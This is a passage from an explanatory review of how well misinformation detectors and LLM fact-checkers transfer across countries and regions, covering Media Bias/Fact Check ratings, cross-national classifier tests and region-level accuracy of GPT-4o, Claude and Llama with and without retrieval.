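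Under Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, a reviewer reads at least ten headlines and five full stories from a publisher. The publisher then gets a score from 0 (best) to 10 on each of four criteria: failed fact-checks from the past five years (40% of the total), quality of sourcing (25%), openness about ownership, funding and authors (25%), and one-sidedness (10%). A separate scale places the publisher between left and right, and the site says this scale is still tailored mainly to American politics.

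A worldwide rating works only if these criteria mean the same thing everywhere, and they may not. A publisher in a country with few fact-checkers will collect few failed fact-checks whatever it prints, so its rating may be too good. A newspaper in exile that hides the names of its owners and reporters for their safety will be marked down for lack of openness. In severe cases the site can put such a publisher in its "questionable" category, which collections usually treat as unreliable. We cannot tell from the rules how often either error happens, and reviewers can use their judgment. But because the first error favors a publisher and the second penalizes one, they would not show up as a simple bias against foreign news.

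Media Bias/Fact Check also gives each publisher a credibility score out of ten. It adds points for factual reporting, political balance, and the publisher's traffic and age, then deducts one point if the publisher's country has limited freedom and two if the country is rated "total oppression". Its *Country Methodology* bases that rating on the average of two indices, from Reporters Without Borders and Freedom House. In the site's example, the Bangkok Post earns six points, which would be "high" credibility, but loses one and is rated "medium". The deduction makes some sense as advice to readers, since a censored newspaper may leave things out, but it is much worse as a training label because it marks down every article for the government's conduct.

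Verhoeven and colleagues took their labels from Media Bias/Fact Check's publisher categories, which this deduction does not affect. They still describe the site's worldview as narrow and US-centric, especially in how it treats publishers from countries whose ambitions conflict with American ones. For instance, the site regards Pravda Report as anti-American propaganda. A publisher can be both hostile to the United States and inaccurate, but a classifier that receives one label for both faults cannot separate them. Verhoeven and colleagues used ratings from October 2024. In January 2025, Media Bias/Fact Check adopted a new method that it says is less strictly American in its politics.

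### How far performance falls within one language

Verhoeven and colleagues built misinfo-general, a collection of articles, to measure how well a classifier performs when conditions change and to make it harder for the classifier to rely on shortcuts. They began with 7.2 million articles that a research group including Horne, Gruppi and Adalı had gathered from 2017 to 2022. They removed duplicates, damaged texts and anything not in English, which left the 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers described in the first section. They also masked publishers' references to themselves. Articles from publishers in the site's "questionable", "conspiracy-pseudoscience" and satire categories counted as unreliable, and all others as reliable.

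The baseline model was DeBERTa-v3, a language model of a type common in this research, which read roughly the first 400 words of each article. Verhoeven and colleagues trained it repeatedly, leaving out one kind of article each time, and compared its score on new articles like those it was trained on with its score on the kind left out.

| What changed | Articles left out of training | Score on familiar kind | Score on left-out kind |
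|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A random sample | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Time | The same publishers in other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Event | Articles with COVID-19 terms | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Topic | The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publisher | The least prolific publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Political lean | Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Political lean | Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
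| Type of unreliable publisher | Conspiracy and pseudoscience | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Type of unreliable publisher | Questionable sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, the scale from the first section on which 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If TP and TN are the numbers of correct flags and correct passes, and FP and FN are the false positives and false negatives, the coefficient is

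(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The coefficient's main advantage over accuracy is that a detector passing everything scores 0, by convention, even in a feed where 95% of items are true and its accuracy would be 95%. The invented detector that was right about 85 articles in 100 would score 0.70. When true and false items are equally common and the detector gets both kinds wrong equally often, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus one. A score of 0.46 would then mean 73% accuracy, and 0.19 would mean just under 60%.

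The classifier was mediocre even before anything was left out. It did especially badly on questionable sources, typically catching fewer than half of the articles, though some of those it missed were probably accurate reports with an unfair label. Leaving out a publisher lowered the score by 0.10 (the table's figures are rounded). Leaving out the left lowered it by 0.19, and leaving out the right lowered it by 0.37, about two-thirds of the original score.

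The pandemic, however, did not worsen the classifier's performance, even though the classifier had never seen words such as "lockdown" used in this context. Verhoeven and colleagues think this is because established publishers wrote about COVID-19 much as they had written about everything else. The test may also have been fairly easy, because they selected articles by keywords such as "mask" and so must have included many that were barely about the pandemic. Even so, the comparison suggests that new subject matter harms performance less than new publishers do, provided that the classifier was trained on articles from the publishers covering the new subject.

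This is a warning for use abroad because even in these tests, all the articles are in English and the great majority of the publishers are American. The right-leaning publishers covered the same elections and presidents as the publishers in the training data, and differed mainly in values and emphasis. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a weak form of moving between cultures, and think the result is a bad sign for stronger forms. The labels in misinfo-general all come from one website and do not change over time, so it mostly tests detectors on new texts. In another country, the prevalence of misinformation and the idea of what counts as misinformation can also differ.

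The comparison with politics is imperfect, because a centrist newspaper in Nairobi may well write more like Reuters than a partisan American website does. If so, a detector could lose less accuracy when moved to another country than when moved to outlets with different politics. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that foreign publishers were easier to classify than American ones, other things being equal, but these publishers wrote in English and had apparently appeared in the classifier's training data. Only direct tests between countries, which the next section covers, can settle this.

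### Does more varied training data help?

The number of different publishers in the training data evidently matters a great deal, and more text from the same publishers cannot replace it. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated their test on unseen publishers, but trained the classifier on only the most prolific publisher in each category. It still had hundreds of thousands of articles to learn from, but its score fell by an average of 0.5 instead of 0.10. The fall shrank as they added a second and a third publisher. By this standard, collections like ISOT, which has only one source of true news, prepare a detector very poorly for a foreign country.

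Variety in the training data also seems to reduce the model's reliance on recognising publishers. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same model to name each article's publisher, it scored only 0.18, far below the 0.46 it reached on reliability. Recognising publishers therefore cannot explain all of its performance in misinfo-general, though it does explain some. Removing individual publishers from training had little effect on the model's predictions for most of them, but it made the model markedly less sure about several large, reputable ones, including the BBC and CBS News. The model would be similarly unsure about a national newspaper it had never seen.

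Kishi and colleagues found an even larger gain. They added about 408,000 articles with source-level labels to each of their smaller collections. F1 on the other collections rose by 27 points on average, while F1 on the home collection fell by only 0.7. The classifier trained on ISOT went from 0.354 to 0.704 on the Kaggle articles. So source-level labels, despite their faults, can be useful when the alternative is a small and uniform collection. However, a classifier trained on the 2019 edition of the large collection scored 0.787 on articles from that edition and 0.613 on the 2020 edition, which had the same labelling rules but a different mix of publishers and events.

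More data helps when it includes the kind of publisher the detector will be used on. The classifier that failed on right-leaning publishers had trained on many articles from the centre and the left, but these did not make up for the lack of right-leaning ones. For a detector to work in Kenya or Peru, the training data probably needs to include Kenyan or Peruvian publishers, or very similar ones, and someone has to judge their reliability. Media Bias/Fact Check rates sources that its users submit or that it comes across in its research, so it is unlikely to rate a regional newspaper in Quechua.

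## What happens when a detector trained in one country is used in another?

Few studies have trained a detector on one country's news and tested it on another's, and their results differ on which type of error increases. Horne and colleagues found that a detector trained on American news flagged much of the reputable British press. In a later study, a detector trained on ISOT, a dataset whose true articles all come from Reuters, flagged a third of the true Indian items and missed half of the false ones. Both results are hard to interpret because the publishers and the way researchers gathered the examples changed along with the country.

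### American and British news

The British test described in the first section was part of a larger experiment. Horne and colleagues started from a 2018 collection of articles whose publishers had factual-reporting scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, here on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5. Five British publishers scored 4 or 5. The researchers then randomly picked five American publishers that also scored 4 or 5 (ABC News, CBS News, NPR, PBS and USA Today) and five publishers from any country that scored 1 or 2 (Infowars, Waking Times, Intellihub, True Pundit and Activist Post). They sampled 1,000 articles from each of the fifteen publishers so that none would dominate.

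They tested each detector in three ways. In the easiest test, they held back a fifth of the articles, so the detector had been trained on other articles from every publisher. In a harder test, they held back a fifth of the publishers. In the third test, across countries, they trained the detector on the unreliable sites and one country's reputable news, then tested it on the other country's reputable news. They averaged the results of the first two tests across 20 runs but ran the country test only once.

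Three of the six versions used the 194 hand-made measurements. The other three used Doc2Vec, software that turns an article into 100 numbers and gives similar texts similar numbers. Each version used either a random forest or a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin. For some versions, the researchers first rescaled the numbers to a common range. The table gives the percentage of articles each version labelled correctly.

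| Version | Trained on US news: familiar publishers | Trained on US news: unseen publishers | Trained on US news: British news | Trained on British news: US news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made, random forest | 90.4 | 66.5 | 48.8 | 78.4 |
| Hand-made, random forest, rescaled | 86.0 | 43.7 | 75.5 | 82.0 |
| Hand-made, support vector machine, rescaled | 85.0 | 79.0 | 41.3 | 64.8 |
| Doc2Vec, random forest | 87.0 | 63.5 | 68.2 | 61.2 |
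| Doc2Vec, random forest, rescaled | 85.0 | 61.1 | 74.2 | 70.0 |
| Doc2Vec, support vector machine, rescaled | 88.5 | 78.7 | 62.1 | 53.2 |

Horne and colleagues describe the country test as containing only reliable news from the other country, and all the unreliable articles had apparently gone into training. If so, the first version's score of 48.8% means that it flagged 51.2% of the British articles, or about 2,560 of 5,000, and a detector that flagged nothing would have scored 100%.

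The rescaled random forest with hand-made measurements, trained on British news, correctly classified 85.4% of articles from familiar publishers and 82.0% of American articles. But it correctly classified only 44.0% of articles from publishers it had not seen. In every version, errors on unseen publishers fell more heavily on unreliable articles, which the detector passed as reliable. The small drop in accuracy on American articles therefore probably means that this version passed most unfamiliar articles, whoever wrote them.

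The other versions fit this explanation. Among those trained on American news, the two support vector machines did best on unseen publishers and flagged 58.7% and 37.9% of the British articles. The rescaled random forest with hand-made measurements did worst on unseen publishers and flagged the fewest British articles, 24.5%. Six versions are too few to establish a rule, but we would expect this pattern if the versions differed largely in how readily they flagged anything unfamiliar.

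Training on British news transferred better than training on American news for all three versions that used hand-made measurements of the text. Horne and colleagues found that the measurements' order of importance in the random forest was much the same for both countries, but the American detector depended heavily on a few measurements, while the British one relied on them more evenly. They suspect this helped, since a detector that uses many clues can lose some of them abroad and still work. But all three Doc2Vec versions transferred better from American to British news, so the advantage depends on how the text is measured, and British news may not be better for training in general.

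The change of country seems to have lowered accuracy beyond the effect of meeting new publishers, but the evidence is weak. The first version was right on 66.5% of articles from unseen publishers and on 48.8% of the British ones. It probably did better than 66.5% on unseen reputable American publishers, since it made more of its mistakes on unseen unreliable sites. However, the results for unseen publishers had a standard deviation of 21 points between runs, which is larger than the gap between the two figures. The British figure also comes from only five newspapers and broadcasters. Articles from one publisher resemble each other, so these 5,000 articles are much weaker evidence than 5,000 independent examples would be.

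Horne and colleagues added British news to the training data and reported that "false positives" increased while overall accuracy held up fairly well. Their positive class is reliable news, so these are unreliable articles that the detector labelled reliable. The balance of the training data may be one reason. If all ten reputable publishers were included with the same five unreliable ones, there were two reliable articles for every unreliable one, and a classifier trained on that mixture leans towards "reliable". Adding a country's reputable press without its unreliable sites may therefore protect its newspapers partly by making the detector more likely to label any article reliable.

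The experiment also had no unreliable sites known to be British. Of its five unreliable sites, Infowars and True Pundit were American, and the other three had no known location. The country test therefore shows how often an American detector might wrongly flag a British newspaper as unreliable, but not whether it would catch a British hoax site.

### What American and Brazilian news have in common

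*An Exploration of Unreliable News Classification in Brazil and The U.S*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, examines which features distinguish unreliable from reliable news in more than one country, and whether the differences run in the same direction. Gruppi, Horne and Adalı collected a month of political news from February and March 2018, with 5,511 articles from 19 Brazilian publishers and 2,841 from 16 American ones. They counted a publisher as unreliable if a fact-checking site, Aos Fatos in Brazil or Snopes in the United States, had caught it publishing at least one maliciously false article.

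Gruppi and colleagues compared the two countries on each feature that differed clearly between reliable and unreliable publishers. A feature scored +1 if the difference ran in the same direction in both countries, for example if unreliable articles had longer sentences in both, and −1 if it ran in opposite directions. The average score was 0.9 for features of length and complexity, 0.58 for punctuation and other features of style, and 0.11 for parts of speech. Unreliable articles in both countries also had more question marks and exclamation marks. The study's description of their language as simpler is doubtful, since its readability formulas rated unreliable articles as harder to read in both countries. This is probably because such formulas count long sentences as harder.

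A detector can go wrong abroad when a feature linked to unreliable articles in one country is linked to reliable articles in another. In the American articles, unreliable publishers used fewer pronouns than reliable ones, but in the Brazilian articles they used more. A detector that learned the American pattern would count a lack of pronouns against an article, which in Brazil would penalize reliable publishers. Parentheses also showed opposite patterns in the two countries, as they were more common in unreliable American articles and in reliable Brazilian ones. Some of these reversals may come from the languages themselves, since Portuguese often drops a subject pronoun where English needs one.

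Gruppi and colleagues then pooled the articles from both countries and trained a classifier on 18 features that mattered in both. It was right 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The separate classifiers were right 85% of the time in Brazil, using 60 features, and 72% in the United States, using 49. They did not train a classifier on one country and test it on the other. Because the pooled classifier had seen Brazilian examples, an American classifier using the same 18 features would probably do no better than 70% in Brazil.

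Emotion is a riskier signal. Many detectors, including the hand-made versions above, count emotional words on the theory that false news is written to frighten or anger readers. *Geo-political bias in fake news detection AI* (Deepak and colleagues, 2024) found a regional bias in how detection methods use this signal. *News about Global North considered Truthful!* summarises that work as showing that emotion plays a distinctive role in news from the Global South. Gruppi and colleagues also measured emotional words, but report agreement between their two countries only for complexity, style and parts of speech. A detector that treats emotion as suspicious would flag more true articles in countries where mainstream newspapers use more emotional language than American ones do. It would also miss more false articles where hoaxes imitate the dry tone of official notices.

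### The "veracity gradient" in Indian news

In *News about Global North considered Truthful!*, Mandava, Deepak and Bhadra start from the subject of an article instead of its style. They propose that articles from publishers in the Global South are more likely to be true when they cover the Global North than when they cover the publisher's own region. They call this the geo-political veracity gradient. For example, an Indian report on an American election would be more likely to be true than an Indian report on an Indian election.

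Mandava and colleagues give an economic argument for why false news should focus more on domestic subjects than news in general does. Publishers funded by advertising cover foreign events because those stories can attract plenty of attention. False news has an additional source of money, because somebody may pay for a story that flatters or damages a politician, a product or a film. That payment makes sense only if the readers can act on what they read. Nobody gains much by paying a Chinese outlet to slander an American presidential candidate, for example, because its readers do not vote in American elections. By the same logic, Northern reports about the South would also be truer than average, but Mandava and colleagues expect this to matter little because Northern media take less interest in Southern topics.

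The conjecture's weak point is its assumption that a false story about a distant country is meant to influence events there. A government can gain at home from false reports that a rival country is in chaos, and a campaign against immigration can use an invented crime in Sweden wherever its readers live. An outlet with no paying client can also invent a story about a Hollywood actor simply because people will click on it. These cases do not refute the conjecture, which is about averages, but they are a reason to test it with data.

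Mandava and colleagues measured it by counting words. They used the ISOT dataset to represent the Global North. To represent the Global South, they combined two sets of Indian news articles from the website Kaggle with FakeNewsIndia, a collection of false news incidents in India. They then reduced all the data to four groups of similar size. The table shows how many items per 10,000 in each group contain a given word or phrase.

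| Word or phrase | True, Indian | False, Indian | True, ISOT | False, ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 508 | 123 | 2,876 | 1,772 |
| Trump | 455 | 244 | 4,483 | 5,334 |
| Clinton | 48 | 15 | 1,017 | 2,192 |
| Britain | 134 | 27 | 716 | 104 |
| Europe | 256 | 48 | 592 | 279 |
| Japan | 250 | 81 | 366 | 52 |

Each word is about two to five times as common in the true Indian items as in the false ones. The two groups are the same size, so the counts can be converted into probabilities. An Indian item containing "United States" has about an 80% chance of being true (508 / (508 + 123)), and one containing "Trump" about 65%, compared with 50% for all Indian items. In ISOT, the two politicians' names are more common in false articles, so the same word can be evidence for truth in one collection and against it in the other.

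These counts fit the conjecture, but they would look much the same if it were false. The false Indian items come, at least in large part, from a collection of incidents recorded as false news in India. People who compile such incidents look for claims that matter to Indians, so their collection would contain few foreign names even if the Indian press published many invented stories about America. The true items come from general news, which always includes foreign coverage. A better test would have the same fact-checkers judge a random sample of Indian articles about the United States and another of Indian articles about India.

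### Two error tables

If the conjecture is right, a detector trained on Northern news should miss much of India's false news, because that news lacks the Northern words the detector relies on. A detector trained on Indian news should learn that Northern words are a sign of truth, and so classify almost everything in a Northern collection as true. To check these predictions, Mandava and colleagues trained FNDNet, a 2020 neural network for detecting false news, on each collection and tested it on the other.

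| Trained on | Tested on | False items missed | True items flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | Indian news | 482 of 937 (51%) | 285 of 890 (32%) | 58% |
| Indian news | ISOT | 847 of 937 (90%) | 6 of 890 (0.7%) | 53% |

As predicted, the detector trained on Indian news passed 95% of the ISOT articles, true and false. More than half of the false ones contain the word "Trump", which is associated with truth in the Indian data.

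The other result supports the prediction less well. Northern words are rare in the false Indian items, but they are also rare in the true ones, of which only one in twenty contains "United States". A detector that had lost its usual clues should do badly on both kinds, and this one did. It labelled 59% of all the items "real", a moderate lean. Mandava and colleagues emphasise the false items it missed, but it also flagged many true ones, and on a platform these would outnumber the misses. If 5% of a feed of 1,000 Indian items were false, then at the rates in the table the ISOT detector would miss about 26 of the 50 false items and flag about 304 of the 950 true ones, so only 7% of its flags would be right.

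The two detectors were about equally bad at telling true from false, with a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.17 for the one trained on ISOT and 0.20 for the one trained on Indian news. Their results in these tables differ mostly because one flags more readily than the other. The operator could change that by moving the threshold. Lowering it for the Indian-trained detector would have produced more flags, both correct and mistaken, so the tables show the direction of error at only one setting. Mandava and colleagues do not give the detectors' scores on their home collections, so it is impossible to say how far each one's performance fell.

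### Did the country cause the errors, or the collection?

ISOT differs from the Indian collections in more than country of origin. For example, its true articles are written in Reuters house style. On the American political claims in LIAR, none of Verma's ISOT-trained classifiers beat always choosing the more common label. A detector that fails on American claims will probably fail on Indian news for the same reason, so its failure there is not evidence of a gap between regions.

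Verma also found that a stronger model's performance can drop more when the material changes. In the test across ISOT's topics, classifiers trained on political articles were tested on others that included world news. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks false articles above true ones across all thresholds, fell by 5.2 points for a simple model based on word counts. It fell by 12.9 points for DistilBERT, a small neural language model that had scored almost perfectly on held-back political articles. FNDNet is also a neural network and may have learned ISOT's peculiarities just as thoroughly. It is unlikely to have relied on the word "Reuters" alone, because it would then have flagged nearly every Indian article.

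The experiment uses Reuters world-news articles to represent true news from the Global North, but Reuters reports from around the world, so some of these articles are presumably about the Global South.

A detector can make large, lopsided errors on new data even when the language stays the same. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that covers about 100 languages, separately on two collections of Urdu news, both with "Pakistan" among their most frequent words. When trained on the Ax-to-Grind collection and tested on the other, Notri-Fact, the model labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles as fake. Only about half were fake, so it mislabelled more than 99% of the true ones. When trained on Notri-Fact and tested on Ax-to-Grind, it did much better, with an F1 of 0.771, compared with 0.954 when tested on Notri-Fact itself.

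Haroon traced the collapse to article length. In Ax-to-Grind, false items average 117 words and true ones 35, because its compilers took true news from short dispatches and false news from longer pieces. The model could do well there by classifying long items as false. In Notri-Fact, both kinds are about 160 or 170 words long, so the model classified everything as false. If one collection had come from Pakistan and the other from Kenya, a researcher might easily have blamed the collapse on the change of country.

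The same mechanism in reverse could explain why the Indian-trained detector labelled 95% of ISOT as true. If the false Indian items are short and the true ones are full articles, a detector could learn to label long items as true. ISOT's true and false articles are both long, averaging around 400 words. Mandava and colleagues do not report the lengths of their Indian items, so this is a guess, but anyone with the data could easily check it.

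To isolate the effect of the country, a researcher would need at least two collections from each country, all built by the same rules. If performance fell more between countries than between collections from the same country, the difference could be attributed to the country. None of these studies has that design, but Horne and colleagues come closest, because their American and British articles came from one collection with one set of ratings, and they also measured the effect of unseen publishers. Their British result is therefore more credible evidence about the effect of country than the Indian one, despite the small number of publishers.

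### When a language model rates the publisher

A more recent study compares how well publisher ratings can be predicted in different countries. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, 18 questions about each publisher, such as its stance on a politician or the credibility of its reporting. They gave the model the publisher's web address but none of its articles, so the answers depended on what the model had learned in training. A classifier then used the answers to predict whether Media Bias/Fact Check rated the publisher's factual reporting as low, mixed or high.

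The best version rated 80.6% of publishers correctly, compared with 57.1% for always answering "high". GPT-3.5 was correct for 51.0% when asked for a rating without the questions and the classifier. The predictions were more accurate for American publishers than for others, and for popular websites than for obscure ones. Mujahid and colleagues attribute both patterns to the model's training text, which presumably contains more about large American outlets.

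This supports the suspicion that language models have too little information about newspapers that rarely appear in their training data. But Mujahid and colleagues compared countries and popularity separately. If the foreign websites in their data also had fewer visitors, obscurity could account for much of the national gap, and a large foreign newspaper might be rated no less accurately than an American one. Their comparison also doesn't separate publishers rated too high from those rated too low, so it doesn't show which mistake is more likely for a foreign newspaper. The ratings they treat as correct come from an American website, which may itself judge foreign publishers less reliably. Newer models are trained on far more text than GPT-3.5 and would probably do better on foreign publishers, though perhaps even better on American ones.

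### Which way the errors ran

The direction of error varied across these tests. Detectors trained on American articles wrongly flagged reputable British ones. Detectors trained on British articles wrongly flagged fewer American articles when they used hand-crafted features, and more when they used Doc2Vec. A detector trained on ISOT made both kinds of error on Indian news, but missed false items at a higher rate, and one trained on Indian news missed nearly all of ISOT's false articles.

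Cultural distance does not predict the result either. Britain is in most respects closer to the United States than India is, but the random forest trained on American news flagged 51% of reputable British articles, while the network trained on ISOT flagged 32% of true Indian ones. The figures come from different detectors, so they do not show that Britain is the harder case, but they undermine the assumption that a detector will be safe in a country that seems similar.

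Knowing which two countries are involved is not enough to predict whether a detector will flag too much or too little. The six American-trained versions flagged between 24.5% and 58.7% of the same British articles. The choice of algorithm and the way the researchers measured the text changed the error by as much as a change of country might. It is therefore too general to say that American detectors flag too much foreign news, or that they let foreign falsehoods through.

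Errors this large are easy to detect. If local journalists checked 100 true articles and 100 false ones and the operator ran the detector on them, each error rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points at most, which is enough to tell a detector that flags half of the true articles from one that flags hardly any. The articles should come from many publishers, because 100 from one newspaper would mostly measure how the detector performs on that newspaper.

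## Do language models that look up evidence close the regional gap?

The detectors in the previous section judged news by its wording, and the wording that signalled falsehood differed between countries. Checking claims against evidence should work more consistently. A notice from Ghana's central bank settles a rumour about the bank however the rumour is worded, so a language model that finds the notice should do as well in Ghana as in the United States. Tests support this when researchers give the model the right document. When the model has to search for one, it does much worse on claims from poorer regions. In the main test so far, searching widened the gap between regions for two of the three models.

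### Three ways to check a claim

Suppose a message says that the bank will withdraw the 200-cedi note next month. A model that checks the message without looking up evidence can rely only on its training text. If the message is newer than that text, the model can only judge how plausible it sounds.

A language model can check a claim with a tool such as a web search engine or a program that fetches Wikipedia pages. It writes a query, reads the results, and then searches again or gives a verdict. This can fail because nobody has published anything about the claim, the search misses the page that would settle it, or the model misreads the page.

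If researchers give the model the right document, it can fail only by misreading that document. Platforms cannot count on having such a document for a new rumour, so this set-up is mainly useful for separating reading errors from search errors.

### Six hundred statements from six regions

Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024), in *Global-Liar*, collected 600 short statements, 100 from each of six regions, half of them true and half false. The false ones came from the news agency AFP's fact-checking service, and the true ones from leading newspapers in each region. They counted Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South, and North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North, although Asia-Pacific includes countries of both kinds. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from memory, and both did worse on statements from the South. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was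 less accurate than the March version, so updates did not reliably help.

In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) tested three newer models on the same collection: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. They replaced 48 of the articles behind the statements and used only articles from before all three models' training cutoffs, so the models may have seen the stories in training. Each model could answer only "true", "false" or "unclear".

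For the search test, the researchers built an agent, a program in which the model decides which tool to use next. It could fetch a Wikipedia article or one section of it, up to 15 times per statement. For the right-document test, they gave the model the article the statement came from. The table shows the percentage of statements each model judged correctly, counting "unclear" as wrong.

| Model | Memory: North | Memory: South | Wikipedia: North | Wikipedia: South | Right document: North | Right document: South |
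|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7 | 55.3 | 42.3 | 23.3 | 99.7 | 97.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0 | 77.7 | 63.0 | 34.0 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89.0 | 75.3 | 88.3 | 72.0 | 99.7 | 98.3 |

When answering from memory, the models were 14 to 19 percentage points less accurate on statements from the Global South than on those from the Global North. Every model was least accurate on Africa, at 43% for GPT-4o, 66% for Claude and 67% for Llama, and leaving Africa out would shrink the gap by roughly a third. Llama was about as accurate on Latin America (83%) as on Asia-Pacific (84%). With only 100 statements per region, a single region's figure can be off by up to ten points, but the shortfall for Africa is too large and too consistent across models to be chance.

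When given the right document, every model scored at least 97% in every region. For false statements, that document was AFP's own fact-check, which normally says that the claim is false, so the models had to do little more than repeat its verdict. The result still shows that the models could read about Africa as well as they read about Europe, at least in English.

Access to Wikipedia made all three models less accurate overall. GPT-4o fell to 32.8% and Claude to 48.5%, both worse than guessing "true" or "false" at random, while Llama lost only two points. The accuracy gap between North and South doubled for Claude, from 14 to 29 points, as it lost 29 points in the North and 44 in the South. The gap grew from 14 to 16 points for Llama and stayed at 19 for GPT-4o.

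The researchers give an example of why Wikipedia was a poor source of evidence. One false statement claimed that Vladimir Putin had made remarks about the lifestyle of "rich Africans". GPT-4o requested a "Controversies" section from Wikipedia's article on Putin, which has none. It then tried "Racism and xenophobia", which also failed, read the section on Putin's public image, and answered "false". The answer was right, but an encyclopedia article is unlikely to list invented quotations. Wikipedia also leaves out most routine news from newspapers in cities such as Nairobi or Amman.

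The results also depended on how well the models used tools. Coelho and colleagues left Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro out of the study because it often failed to call the functions. Current models are much better at searching, and the open web holds far more than Wikipedia, so the collapse in GPT-4o's and Claude's performance in this test is probably a poor guide to how their successors would do. The lack of pages about some claims is a more lasting problem.

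### What kind of errors the models made

Calling a true statement false does a different kind of harm from answering "unclear", so this table breaks down the errors on the 300 true and 300 false statements.

| Model and set-up | True statements called false | True statements called unclear | False statements called true | False statements called unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, memory | 5 | 75 | 21 | 109 |
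| GPT-4o, Wikipedia | 3 | 213 | 4 | 183 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, memory | 6 | 30 | 36 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Wikipedia | 7 | 182 | 17 | 103 |
| Llama 3.3, memory | 11 | 3 | 89 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3, Wikipedia | 26 | 18 | 69 | 6 |

From memory, the models called 5 to 11 of the 300 true statements false. This false positive rate of 1.7% to 3.7% is far lower than the rates at which the American-trained classifiers flagged reputable British news.

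Coelho and colleagues do not split these counts by region, but the totals are too small for wrong flags to explain most of the gap. Answering from memory, GPT-4o made 58 more errors on the South than on the North, Claude 43 more and Llama 41 more. Even if every wrong flag had fallen on the South, these flags would account for only 5, 6 and 11 of those extra errors, respectively. The rest must be falsehoods the models accepted or statements they could not decide.

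The more common of these two errors depended on the model. Llama rarely answered "unclear" and accepted 89 of the 300 false statements as true. A platform using it would let through about three false claims in ten, and probably more from Africa. GPT-4o was more cautious, and 184 of its 210 errors were "unclear" answers.

The platform must decide what to do with posts that the model labels "unclear", and that choice works much like a threshold. If the platform lets them pass, GPT-4o answering from memory catches 57% of false statements and flags under 2% of true ones. If the platform lowers their reach until someone has checked them, it catches 93% of false statements and restricts 27% of true ones. When GPT-4o uses Wikipedia, the second policy would catch nearly all false statements but restrict 72% of true ones. The "unclear" label then barely helps separate true from false, since GPT-4o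 gave it to 71% of true statements and 61% of false ones.

Platforms could instead send posts the model labels "unclear" to human reviewers, but this would take many people. In a feed of 1,000 posts of which 5% are false, GPT-4o's rates imply that people would review about 256 posts when the model works from memory and about 705 when it searches Wikipedia. The queue would also be uneven, and the regions that need the most review often have the fewest fact-checkers. With Wikipedia, all but seven of GPT-4o's 403 errors were "unclear" answers, so it must have answered "unclear" to about three-quarters of the Southern statements and to between 55% and 58% of the Northern ones.

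Searching for evidence can also increase the number of wrong flags. Coelho and colleagues write that Wikipedia access reduced wrong flags for all the models, but by their own counts, these rose from 11 to 26 for Llama and from 6 to 7 for Claude. Llama also caught more false statements with access, 225 instead of 207. But in a feed where 5% of posts are false, the extra wrong flags would still lower its precision from about 50% to 31%.

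The test probably makes wrong flags look rarer than they would be on a platform. Its true statements are sentences from well-known newspapers and its false ones are rumours that AFP debunked, so a model could get many answers right by accepting whatever reads like newspaper prose. A true post that a Lagos resident writes in a hurry about a flooded road would not read that way. The regional gap may also partly reflect style, if the models know the prose of American newspapers better than that of African ones.

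### Few claims have an earlier fact-check to find

Claim matching could bring a platform close to the right-document set-up, because when a post repeats a claim that someone has already checked, the earlier fact-check supplies the evidence. It works across borders only if fact-checkers elsewhere have dealt with the same claim. In *Lost in Translation*, Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in more than 250,000 fact-checks in 95 languages, mostly from the pandemic years 2020 to 2022. They used software that gives sentences with similar meanings similar numbers, whatever their language, and grouped fact-checks whose numbers were close enough to count as the same claim.

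Only 11.7% of the claims had more than one fact-check. About a third of those (33.8%) had fact-checks in more than one language, and four-fifths of these multilingual cases stayed within one language family. So roughly 4% of all the claims were fact-checked in more than one language, and less than 1% in more than one language family. A database of Spanish fact-checks would therefore help somewhat with Portuguese posts but very little with Yoruba ones.

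These percentages are rough, because the share with more than one fact-check rises to about 32% under a looser definition of "the same claim" and falls to 7% under a stricter one. The period studied favoured claims that cross between languages, since the word most typical of claims in several languages was "Pfizer", while "law" and "government" were more typical of claims in a single language. But a rumour that spreads in a language without fact-checkers does not appear in the data, so the true number of claims that cross may be higher. Of the 181 organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network, 86 worked in English, followed by 11 in Spanish and 10 in French.

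Quelle and colleagues also found that claims change more when they spread to another language. This makes automatic matching risky, because a verdict on a claim about one country's vaccine programme may be wrong for a similar claim about another country's.

Even when a fact-check exists, software may fail to find it. Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, searched a multilingual database for fact-checks matching 1,239 posts. Their better search model ranked the right one first for 38.8% of the posts and put it among the top 20 for 88.5%. Some entries came up repeatedly regardless of the post's topic, and the one that most often ranked first was a fragment of computer code that was in the database by mistake. When a language model, Qwen3 8B, judged whether each result was relevant,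 the share of correct first choices rose to 63.1%.

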